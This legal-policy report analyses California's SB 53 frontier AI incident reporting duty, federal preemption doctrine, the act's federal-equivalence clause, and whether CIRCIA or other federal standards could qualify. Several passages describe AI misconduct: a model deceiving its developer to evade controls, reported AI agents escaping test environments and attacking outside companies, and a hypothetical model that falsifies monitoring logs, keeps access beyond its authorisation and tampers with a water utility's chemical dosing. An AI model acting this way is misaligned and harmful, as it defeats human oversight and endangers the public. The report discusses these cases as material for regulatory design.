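# Federal-Equivalence Clauses and Preemption Challenges to State Frontier AI Incident Reporting

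## State incident reporting duties and the ways federal law can displace them

A state incident reporting duty requires a company to tell a state agency when something goes seriously wrong with its product. California has imposed this duty on developers of the most powerful AI models since 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal executive opposes state AI laws of this kind in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, and bills in Congress would limit them.

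Federal law can displace state reporting duties in two ways. One is preemption, the constitutional doctrine under which federal law overrides state law. The other is a clause in SB 53 that lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own standard.

### What California requires

SB 53 is mainly a law about information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the act, describes a dilemma for lawmakers in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy and rules written too late may leave the public exposed. California responded by letting developers design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose it, and giving public bodies the evidence to check their claims. Incident reports are one source of that evidence, so if a federal law displaced the reporting duty, the state would first lose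 information it needs to check those claims.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenues above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. CalMatters (2025) gave Google and OpenAI as examples of the companies concerned.

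By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these thresholds. It must follow a definition in federal law so far as that definition fits the act's purposes. The department invited public comment on the question until June 2026 through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The state has thus chosen to write the act so that federal law can influence whom it covers.

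A critical safety incident is, roughly, an event in which a frontier model, or theft of or tampering with one, leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. Catastrophic means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

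California's reporting threshold is high. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that advocates wanted to lower it after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies. Newsom told state agencies to look at adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November he published recommendations that, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), include wider incident reporting. These are proposals, so the statutory definition still stands. If the Legislature widens it, a federal standard that matches the current California duty could fall short of the new one.

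A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must instead notify an appropriate authority, which may be a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Some summaries slightly misstate the 24-hour rule. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for instance, at one point applies it to incidents that involve death or serious injury, whereas the statutory trigger is an imminent risk of either. The statute makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour one but does not specify whether a developer that has notified the police must still report to OES, so a cautious developer would presumably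 do both.

The short report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Developers file through a confidential portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though OES or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, OES must also produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary.

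A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must file the same reports. The companies with the most to lose from the duty are therefore also the ones best able to pay for a lawsuit challenging it.

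### How federal law overrides state law

Preemption is based on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges even when state law conflicts. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes the forms of preemption that the Supreme Court has recognized.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. Federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

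Field preemption does not require such wording. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Nuclear safety is one such field, so a state may not write its own safety rules for reactors, even stricter ones.

Courts also infer conflict preemption, which arises when nobody could obey both the state and federal law at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In 2012 the Supreme Court held on the second ground that Arizona could not prohibit unauthorized immigrants from seeking work.

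Impossibility preemption looks like a weak challenge to state incident reporting. The Supreme Court reads "impossible" loosely, but a developer can ordinarily send one report to the federal government and another to California. Complying with both laws would be impossible only if federal law forbade the state report, as a secrecy rule might. There is more room to argue that state reporting obstructs a federal scheme, because that argument depends on what Congress was trying to do.

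Congress's purpose is the main question in every preemption case. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently. Even if a statute's preemption clause does not cover a particular state law, a court may still find that the rest of the statute implicitly displaces it. A federal AI statute could therefore displace state incident reporting duties without mentioning them.

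The closest precedent comes from shipping. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Washington State required tankers bound for its waters to report collisions, groundings, near misses and other incidents anywhere in the world. Each report had to cover the known causes and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a unanimous Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the rule. Washington had argued that its requirement was similar to the federal one. The Court answered that similarity was no defence, and that Congress had intended the Coast Guard's regulations to be the "sole source" of a vessel's reporting duties on these matters. It added that the state rule was a significant burden because of its cost and the risk that a shipowner would break it innocently.

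An AI developer could borrow much of this reasoning. A company that operates nationally may have to report one incident to several states, in different forms and by different deadlines, and the Court in *Locke* counted that sort of accumulation as a harm. But the decision depended on a federal statute that directed the Coast Guard to prescribe which casualties ships must report and how. The Court also refused to apply the presumption in the state's favour because Congress has regulated maritime commerce since 1789. A challenger to SB 53 would need to identify a comparable federal reporting scheme for AI, and could not point to two centuries of federal AI regulation. *Locke* is better read as showing what could happen to SB 53 if Congress created such a scheme than as showing that the law is already invalid.

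The case also shows that a saving clause, a provision that protects state law from preemption, can protect little if Congress drafts it narrowly. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 contained saving clauses that preserved the states' power to impose "additional" requirements concerning oil discharges. Washington still lost, because the Court held that the clauses applied only to the part of the act that contained them, which dealt with liability and compensation, and did not protect rules on how ships operate.

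### Ceilings and floors

Express, field and conflict preemption describe how federal law comes to displace state law, while ceiling and floor preemption describe how much state law it displaces. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than federal law does. Under federal vehicle safety law, for example, a state may not enforce a safety standard for cars that differs from the federal one on the same point. Floor preemption displaces only state laws that protect people less than federal law does. Federal hazardous waste law, for example, expressly allows states to impose more stringent requirements.

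Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report an AI incident to a federal office. If the federal rule were a ceiling, it would displace California's stricter 15-day deadline, whereas a federal floor would leave that deadline in place. Real comparisons would be harder, because a federal duty might allow more time but cover many more kinds of incident. Someone would then have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or item by item, and the wording of the federal statute would largely determine the answer.

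SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", and its parts are severable, so the rest stands if a court strikes one down. The practical value lies in the severability, since the Supremacy Clause would displace preempted provisions even if the act didn't mention preemption. A federal law aimed only at incident reporting could remove that duty but leave in place the act's requirements for published safety frameworks and its whistleblower protections. SB 53 also preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

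### Why equivalence is different

A developer may end up subject to a federal standard under either preemption or a federal-equivalence clause, but the two differ in who decides. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law whether or not the state agrees, and a court settles any dispute about how far. Under SB 53's equivalence clause, California chooses to accept a federal standard through an OES regulation designating it, and OES must revoke the designation if the standard no longer meets the state's test.

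If a federal agency required developers to report the same incidents to it within 10 days, and the rule did not preempt state law, developers would have to report to both the agency and California until OES designated the federal rule. After that, a developer that opted in could meet California's requirement by complying with the federal rule. If the agency later extended its deadline to 60 days, OES would have to withdraw the designation, and California's 15-day duty would apply again. If Congress had instead made the federal rule a ceiling on state requirements, California could not enforce its 15-day deadline after the extension.

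Equivalence clauses can also cover federal documents that cannot preempt state law. OES may designate a guidance document, which typically is not binding and so could not override a state statute by its own force. A developer that chose to follow it would meet a state obligation by complying with a voluntary federal standard.

Newsom took a similar view when he signed the bill. In his signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), he wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", the state would need to act to align the two and spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements. He made no such commitment for a weaker federal standard. California can insist on that condition as long as federal law leaves it the choice, but a federal ceiling would bind the state even if the federal standard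 were weaker.

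## How California's federal-equivalence clause works

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code sets up the state's incident reporting system, including the duty to report. Subdivisions (h) to (j) allow a developer to satisfy the section by meeting a federal standard that OES has designated by regulation. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) called this a "potential safe harbor". OES does not appear to have designated any standard yet.

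The evidence for that is thin. In May 2026, the Cal OES reporting page directed developers to the state portal and mentioned no federal alternative. If a designation were in force, the page would be the natural place to explain how developers should declare that they were using it. But California agencies publish proposed regulations in a separate state register, so a proposal could be under way without appearing on the page.

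### What a federal standard must contain

Under subdivision (h), OES "may" designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. SB 53 sets no deadline for OES to consider a federal standard and gives developers no right to a designation, so OES could reject a standard that met every condition. California's general rulemaking law lets anyone petition a state agency to adopt a regulation, but the agency can refuse.

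To qualify, the federal text must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The word "substantially" lets OES accept a federal standard that differs from California's in some respects. Summaries of the clause tend to omit the word, including Wilson Sonsini's and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September.

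The federal text must also be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". A general cybersecurity law could require faster reports than California does and still fail this condition if Congress did not intend it to address catastrophic risk from AI.

A federal standard can qualify without requiring any report to California. Federal reporting rules normally send reports to federal agencies, so few would qualify if the state insisted on its own copy. But this means OES could designate a standard under which it never learns of an incident.

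### How a developer switches to the federal standard

A designation does not affect a developer until the developer declares to OES that it intends to comply through the federal standard. SB 53 does not set a form or minimum duration for the declaration, and the developer can revoke it at any time. The act also does not require the declaration to come before an incident. Read literally, it would let a developer discover an incident, wait two weeks, and then choose the federal standard because its deadline was later. OES could prevent this by requiring advance notice in the designating regulation.

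The public might be able to find out which companies had switched, because the state's public records exemption for incident reports does not mention these declarations.

Once a developer has made its declaration, the law treats it as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. Read literally, that phrase refers to how fully the developer meets the federal standard, not how closely the standard matches the state duty. Suppose OES had designated a standard that covered every kind of critical safety incident except a model deceiving its developer. On the literal reading, a developer that met the whole standard would satisfy all of section 22757.13 and would not have to tell anyone about a deceptive model.

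A court might instead limit the protection to the kinds of incident the federal standard covers. That reading fits the act's purposes better, and SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to serve those purposes. OES can avoid the argument by refusing to designate a standard with such a gap.

If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it, that failure violates SB 53. The Legislature evidently wanted California to keep a claim against such a developer. Whether the Constitution allows a state to punish the breach of a federal standard is a separate question.

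Under subdivision (j), OES "shall" revoke a designation if the federal text changes and no longer meets the conditions in subdivision (h). OES has no corresponding duty to designate a standard that does meet them.

### One incident, reported two ways

Alder, a hypothetical large frontier developer, uses one of its own frontier models to write software. Its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the activity logs they use to monitor it and has kept access to systems after that access was supposed to end. This behavior happened outside any test designed to provoke it, and it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. It is therefore a critical safety incident, even though nobody is hurt.

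Three days later, the engineers find that the model has obtained working credentials for a California water utility and has begun to change the chemical dosing. This creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so California's 24-hour rule applies from the moment of discovery.

Suppose a federal rule requires a report to a federal office within 10 days, and a warning to the same office within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The table compares what happens if Alder reports to California with what happens if OES has designated the federal rule and Alder has declared its intent to comply with that rule instead.

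| Time since discovery | Alder reports to California | Alder uses the federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Only Alder knows. | Only Alder knows. |
| By day 4 | Alder warns an appropriate authority, such as the county sheriff. | Alder warns the federal office, which decides whether to alert anyone in California. |
| By day 10 | Alder owes no further report yet. | Alder reports to the federal office. OES receives nothing. |
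| By day 15 | Alder reports to OES, which must review the report and may pass it to the federal government. | California's deadline passes, and Alder is still in compliance. |
| The following year | OES's annual summary takes in the incident, without naming Alder. | The summary leaves the incident out, unless the federal office has shared the report and OES has reviewed it. |

The day 4 row assumes that OES would accept a federal emergency warning in place of a local one, which it might not. A designated federal standard can replace the 24-hour rule because that rule is part of section 22757.13. The federal standard can qualify without requiring a report "to the State of California", but this exception doesn't cover reports to local authorities such as a county sheriff. OES could reasonably decide that a federal rule is not substantially equivalent if the sheriff may not be told about a poisoned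 water supply.

The statute is unclear on whether a developer that has warned the police must still report to OES. The day 15 row is based on the view of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that it must, and that it would "still have 15 days" to do so. A committee analysis does not bind a court, but it is good evidence of what lawmakers thought they were voting for.

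Suppose instead that Alder reports to the federal office on day 12. It has broken the federal rule and therefore violated SB 53, although California's own deadline is still three days away. A developer that opts for a stricter federal rule gives up the extra time the state rule would have allowed. Alder could revoke its declaration and report to OES before day 15, but nothing in SB 53 undoes the earlier violation.

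California might never find out that there had been an incident or that the report was late. OES would know from the declaration that Alder was using the federal rule, but it would depend on the federal office, a journalist or someone inside Alder to tell it about the incident.

### What California would lose

When an incident is reported only to the federal government, California's most direct loss is the chance to respond. OES coordinates the state's emergency response, and a report on day 15 could prompt it to check whether other utilities were exposed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to triage AI incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. For incidents reported only to the federal government, a federal office would do that triage.

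The state would also lose data. The annual summary that OES must produce covers only incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's California Agency Reports register, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and showed none filed as of August 2026. If OES has made no designation, the first summary should draw on every report that developers were obliged to file. Later summaries could be misleading. If two large companies switched to a federal standard and the number of incidents fell from six to two, a legislator could not tell whether AI had become safer or incidents were being reported elsewhere. OES could reduce the confusion by stating in each summary how many developers had declared that they would follow a federal standard.

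Members of the public could still report incidents to OES, because the clause changes only what developers must do. Large developers would still have to send OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In Alder's case, such a summary might describe the danger of a model that evades monitoring, but it would not have to describe the incident.

SB 53 does not require federal agencies to share the reports they receive, and a California statute could not impose that duty. Because designation is discretionary, OES could decline to designate a federal standard until the agency agreed to share reports. OES would have a weaker case for designating the standard and then also ordering developers to send the state a copy, because the statute treats a developer that meets the federal standard as already in compliance.

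An older California law works differently. Civil Code section 1798.82 requires businesses to notify residents when someone acquires their unencrypted personal data without authorization. A health provider or insurer subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, satisfies the state's rules on the content of the notice if it has "complied completely" with the corresponding federal rules. It must still follow the rest of the section, including the requirement to send the Attorney General a sample of any notice that goes to more than 500 Californians.

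The data breach rule therefore spares companies from drafting two notices, and the state still learns of the breach. The statute also names the federal provision, so no agency has to judge whether it is good enough. SB 53 gives developers much more relief, since one federal report can replace the state report entirely, but it leaves OES to judge whether the federal rule is adequate. As a middle course, the drafters could have let developers send California a copy of the federal report by the federal deadline, which would have avoided most of the duplication and kept the state informed.

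### How close is "substantially equivalent"?

SB 53 does not define the phrase, so OES would have to interpret it by regulation, and a court might have to review that interpretation. The comparison is between the federal standards for critical safety incident reporting and those "required by this section". That wording helps identify which features a federal standard has to match.

Deadlines clearly count toward equivalence, because section 22757.13 sets them. A federal deadline of 20 days might be close enough to California's 15, but 60 days would be hard to defend, and so would a standard that required no fast warning for emergencies.

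The definition of an incident also matters, because the federal standard must concern "critical safety incident reporting" and SB 53 defines such incidents. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, so any federal rule about AI that causes deaths or injuries would cover many of those incidents. A federal rule would be most likely to miss the fourth category, deception by a model, which is also the most valuable to a regulator because it can give warning before anyone is hurt. A federal standard that omits it should not qualify, whatever its reporting deadline.

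According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers had narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", which makes the state duty easier for a federal standard to match. If the Legislature widened the duty, as Newsom has recommended, OES might have to revoke an existing designation even though the federal standard had not changed.

The content of the report should cause little trouble, since California requires four simple items and a federal form would probably require more. But a federal rule written with commercial products in mind might omit one of California's items, whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model.

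The text suggests that a federal standard can qualify without penalties. This point is more contentious, since one could argue that such a standard is not equivalent to a state duty backed by fines of up to $1 million. But California's penalties are in a different section, 22757.15, so they are not among the requirements that "this section" imposes. The clause also makes failure to comply with the federal standard a state violation, so a sanction applies even if the federal standard has none. And the Legislature expressly allowed OES to designate guidance documents, which rarely carry penalties. OES could still use its discretion to refuse to designate a standard without penalties, but it probably could not claim that the statute required it to refuse.

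### Complying with guidance that binds nobody

SB 53's equivalence clause covers non-binding guidance because it includes federal documents that "state" standards as well as those that impose requirements, and lets a developer comply by "meeting the standards". If a developer declares that it will comply by following a guidance document, failing to follow it violates California law while the declaration stands. The developer can return to reporting to OES at any time.

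That works well if the guidance is precise. If a federal agency advised developers to report specified incidents to a named office within 10 days, anyone could check whether a developer had done so. If the agency instead advised them to report "promptly" and "where appropriate", the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach of either. And if the guidance described good reporting but named no office to receive the reports, a company could claim to meet the standard with an internal memo. OES should treat vagueness as a reason not to designate guidance. A standard that a developer can meet without telling any government about an incident is not equivalent to a duty to report.

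### When the federal standard changes

Even when OES has a duty to revoke a designation, the designation stays in force until OES revokes the regulation. In that period, a developer that has declared its intent to follow the federal standard remains protected by meeting it, even if the federal agency has weakened the standard.

The delay could be long enough to affect when a developer must report. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to allow at least 45 days for public comment before repealing a regulation, and a state office must then review the repeal. Suppose a federal agency extended its deadline from 10 days to 60 on 1 July, and a developer discovered an incident the next day. Even if OES published its proposal to revoke that same 1 July, the comment period would run until mid-August. The developer could claim that it had until 31 August to report, instead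 of 17 July under California's ordinary rule.

OES could shorten the gap by using the state's faster emergency rulemaking procedure. It could also designate a dated version of the federal text, so that the designation would never cover a later, weaker version. SB 53 does not specify what a developer must do about an incident still unreported when a designation ends, but the designating regulation could.

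Subdivision (h) would be harder to apply if a federal agency left its reporting rule on the books but closed the office that reads the reports, or announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its conditions concern what the federal text requires and what it is intended to do. If the text stayed the same, a developer could argue that the conditions were still met and that OES had no duty to revoke. OES could probably still repeal its own regulation, but it would have to choose to do so.

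### Does a federal failure carry a penalty?

Subdivision (i) makes a failure to meet the federal standard "a violation of this chapter". However, the penalty section allows fines against a large frontier developer only for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making certain false statements, failing to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13", or failing to follow its own safety framework.

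A developer that reported to nobody would easily fit the list, because it would lose the clause's protection by failing to meet the federal standard and would not have reported to OES either. Alder's late report is a closer case. The Attorney General could argue that section 22757.13 incorporates the federal deadline once a developer has chosen it, so a report on day 12 was not made "as required". Alder could reply that it did report the incident, and did so before California's own deadline.

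The case is even weaker if Alder reported on time but omitted a detail that only the federal form requests. The omission violates the chapter, but calling it a failure to report an incident is a stretch. The Attorney General might instead argue that the federal report is a document the chapter requires Alder to transmit, and that an incomplete one is not "compliant". The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally would support that argument, although courts are often reluctant to extend a penalty to conduct that a statute does not clearly cover. The Legislature could remove the doubt by adding a breach of subdivision (i) to the list.

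Calling the failure a violation matters even without a fine, because SB 53 protects some employees who report violations. It covers those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the chapter and they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority. An Alder safety engineer who disclosed a missed federal report in this way would be protected. Since OES would not see the federal reports, such an employee might be the state's best chance of learning about a breach. The same protection applies at the smaller frontier developers that SB 53 does not fine.

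### A narrower offer than OpenAI requested

While the bill was before the Legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to accept outside standards. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed treating developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework" or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. His example of such a framework was the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. OpenAI had just announced that it intended to sign the European code. It had also committed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, on testing its models for national security risks.

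Lehane argued that national bodies have access to sensitive information and security expertise, so they could carry out tests that a state "simply cannot do". He also warned that inconsistent rules would burden American companies competing with Chinese ones. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, alongside a post that contrasted clear national standards with a "patchwork of state rules".

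The argument about expertise is good for testing but poor for incident reports, because a state needs no classified information to receive a short statement that something has gone wrong, and its own police and emergency services may have to respond. A company's promise to let a federal body test its models would not ensure that California heard about an accident six months later.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records two rounds of amendments after the letter, on 2 and 5 September. According to the Senate's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the second round enacted the act under its present name. The 5 September version contained the equivalence clause, and the Assembly committee suggested in its analysis of that version that the clause "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". The committee's list of changes addressing opponents'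 concerns does not include the clause, and its analysis does not attribute the idea to OpenAI. The timing and the resemblance make some influence plausible but do not prove it. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day.

OpenAI got much less than it had asked for. The clause does not recognize European commitments, and it requires a developer to meet a standard, whereas Lehane had proposed that signing up to one should be enough. A CAISI testing agreement would probably not qualify even if it mentioned incidents, because an agreement between a company and a federal agency is not clearly a "law, regulation, or guidance document."

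The largest difference is in scope. Lehane wanted federal or European commitments to satisfy California's requirements generally, whereas the clause treats a developer as complying only with "this section", meaning section 22757.13. Section 22757.12 requires developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, and to send OES summaries of internal risk assessments. OES cannot waive these duties, however thorough a federal standard is.

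The two sections also interact, because a large developer's published framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer can be fined for not following it. If Alder's framework promised to notify OES of incidents, Alder would have to either keep notifying OES after switching to the federal standard or amend the framework. Alder would have to publish any material amendment within 30 days with a justification, and the public would then learn of the switch.

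In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) described the clause in similarly limited terms, calling it a "compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements" and presenting it as the bill's answer to duplicate federal and state rules. He left any further alignment to the Legislature, which he encouraged to monitor federal action and adjust state law while keeping SB 53's "high bar". On the day of the signing, SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who welcomed the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", but added "if implemented correctly".

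### Other places where SB 53 gives way

Only SB 53's equivalence clause lets a developer substitute a federal reporting standard for the state's, but other provisions, besides the one on preemption, also account for federal law. Developers may redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law, and OES must keep information out of its annual summary for the same reasons. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which removes some harms from the reporting duty.

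By default, though, federal and state duties add up, because SB 53 describes its obligations as "cumulative" with those under other law.

SB 53's provision on federal contracts could keep more information from California than its length suggests. Where the law "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, the contract prevails, but only to the extent of the conflict. Suppose the Defense Department bought a model from Alder under a contract that barred Alder from disclosing any malfunction outside the department. If the model then injured someone through a loss of control, Alder could not report to OES without breaching the contract, so the state reporting duty would not apply. A contract that merely required Alder to tell the department as well would create no strict conflict, because Alder could make both reports.

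This exception has none of the safeguards in the equivalence clause. OES does not have to approve the contract, the contract does not have to contain an equivalent reporting standard, and the developer does not have to declare that it is relying on the exception. The word "strictly" limits the exception to genuine conflicts. But a federal agency that wanted to keep California from learning about particular incidents could try to do so by contract, without a new law from Congress or a designation from OES.

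## Which existing federal standards could pass California's test

As of early December 2026, OES could not properly designate any existing federal standard. Each candidate lacks the reporting standards that California's test requires, the purpose it requires, or both. Federal cybersecurity law sets firm deadlines but concerns attacks on computer systems. The federal documents on dangerous AI either contain no reporting standard or leave reporting to the companies.

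The strongest binding candidate is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents. The closest in subject is a set of voluntary practices for AI agents that three federal agencies published in October 2026. The table compares both, and five weaker candidates, with California's reporting duty in the top row.

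| Instrument | Reporting duty | Deadline | What counts as an incident | Recipient | Binding? | Aimed at catastrophic risk from AI? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Death, injury or catastrophe involving a frontier model, or dangerous deception by one | OES, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | Yes | Yes | – |
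| CIRCIA | Report substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments | Serious compromise of the reporting company's systems or data | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Yes, once the final rule takes effect | No | Fails |
| October 2026 practices for AI agents | Share information on control incidents and near misses | No firm deadline known | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls | Three federal agencies | No | Probably | Fails, but closest in subject |
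| Super Intelligence Force's October 2026 demand | Disclose incidents involving AI models | "Immediately" | Not defined | Federal officials, through a process still in design | Doubtful | Partly | Fails |
| White House Accord | None to government | None | Not defined | The company's own board committee | No | Partly | Fails |
| CAISI testing agreements | None known | None known | Not defined | CAISI, which tests the models | Only on companies that sign | Partly | Fails |
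| June 2026 pre-release review | Early access to new models | Before release | Not defined | Federal reviewers | No | Partly | Fails |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Report on training plans and safety tests | Quarterly | Not defined | Commerce Department | Never took effect | Partly | Fails |

### CIRCIA and its 72-hour deadline

Congress left most of the details of CIRCIA to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 statutory deadline for the final version, and sent that version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November. The National Law Review, in *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), expects it to take effect in early 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report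 incidents to CISA.

CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule would cover a company in one of those sectors if it exceeds the small-business size limit or meets a sector-specific criterion. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would almost certainly cover a developer with revenue above $500 million. It might not cover a start-up that had trained a frontier model but earned little, although SB 53 would still require that start-up to report.

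Large developers might not be covered either. CISA held public meetings on the rule in June, and many participants wanted to drop the size test, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). If CISA agreed, an AI company would be covered only if it met one of the sector criteria.

CIRCIA requires a covered company to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred. This is much shorter than California's 15-day deadline but longer than its 24-hour deadline for emergencies. CIRCIA's only 24-hour deadline applies to ransom payments. If CIRCIA were Alder's only reporting duty, Alder could wait three days before reporting that its model was changing the dosing at a water plant.

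### Which AI incidents are cyber incidents

CIRCIA applies to a substantial event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. Under the proposed rule, a company would have to report an event that caused a serious loss of data or service, endangered safety, disrupted operations, or came through a significant compromise of a third party such as a supplier.

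CIRCIA would normally require a report when a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, are stolen. That report would come earlier than the one under SB 53, which requires a report only once the theft leads to death or injury.

Misuse of a model usually would not qualify. If a customer used Alder's model to design a pathogen that killed 60 people, Alder would have to report the deaths to California but not to CISA, because nobody would have compromised its computers.

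Loss of control is harder to classify because CIRCIA generally places the duty on the company whose systems suffer the incident. In the water example, the utility would probably have to report because its systems are under attack. Alder might have a separate incident, since its model kept access to Alder's systems after that access was supposed to end. But if the model had attacked the utility using only access that Alder had granted it, Alder could argue that its own systems were never compromised. California puts the duty on the developer in either case.

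Deception by a model may or may not count as a cyber incident. Falsified activity logs damage the integrity of a company's data, so Alder's incident might count if the damage were substantial. A model that misled its engineers about its plans without altering any records would probably not have caused a cyber incident, even if it had made a catastrophe much more likely.

CIRCIA could also require reports of incidents that California's law does not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Hugging Face, as the victim, might well have had to report it under CIRCIA if the rule had been in force and covered the company.

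CIRCIA would therefore require some reports that California does not and omit others that California does. A report about a harmless server outage does not make up for a missing report about a lethal pathogen, so the two duties are not substantially equivalent, even though the federal deadline is shorter.

CIRCIA also fails the test's purpose condition. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of what a frontier model might do or help someone do, while Congress passed CIRCIA to improve the government's view of cyber threats to critical infrastructure. One could argue that preventing a deadly attack on a power grid also reduces catastrophic risk, but if that were enough, almost any public safety law would satisfy the condition.

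Other federal cyber rules have the same defect. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists two that already apply. Cleared defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must disclose cyber incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of deciding they are material. Both deadlines are shorter than California's ordinary one, but neither rule addresses catastrophic risk from AI.

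### A federal version of the same device

Under CIRCIA's own equivalence clause, a company need not report to CISA if the law requires it to give another federal agency substantially similar information on a substantially similar timetable, and that agency has an agreement to share the report with CISA.

CIRCIA's exception is stricter than California's. It guarantees that CISA still receives the information, whereas OES could designate a standard that leaves the state uninformed. It also applies only where an entity is legally required to report to the other agency, so voluntary guidance would not qualify. California's law gives OES more freedom to accept weak substitutes, so OES itself has to exercise the caution that Congress wrote into CIRCIA.

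CISA's proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Fein and colleagues report that companies called for more coordination with the federal health privacy law, the securities disclosure rules and state regimes, but that CISA would not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. The White House has been more encouraging. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Still, the federal exception has been law since 2022 and has not yet spared anyone a report, which is a reason for caution among companies that expect SB 53's similar clause to prevent duplicate reporting.

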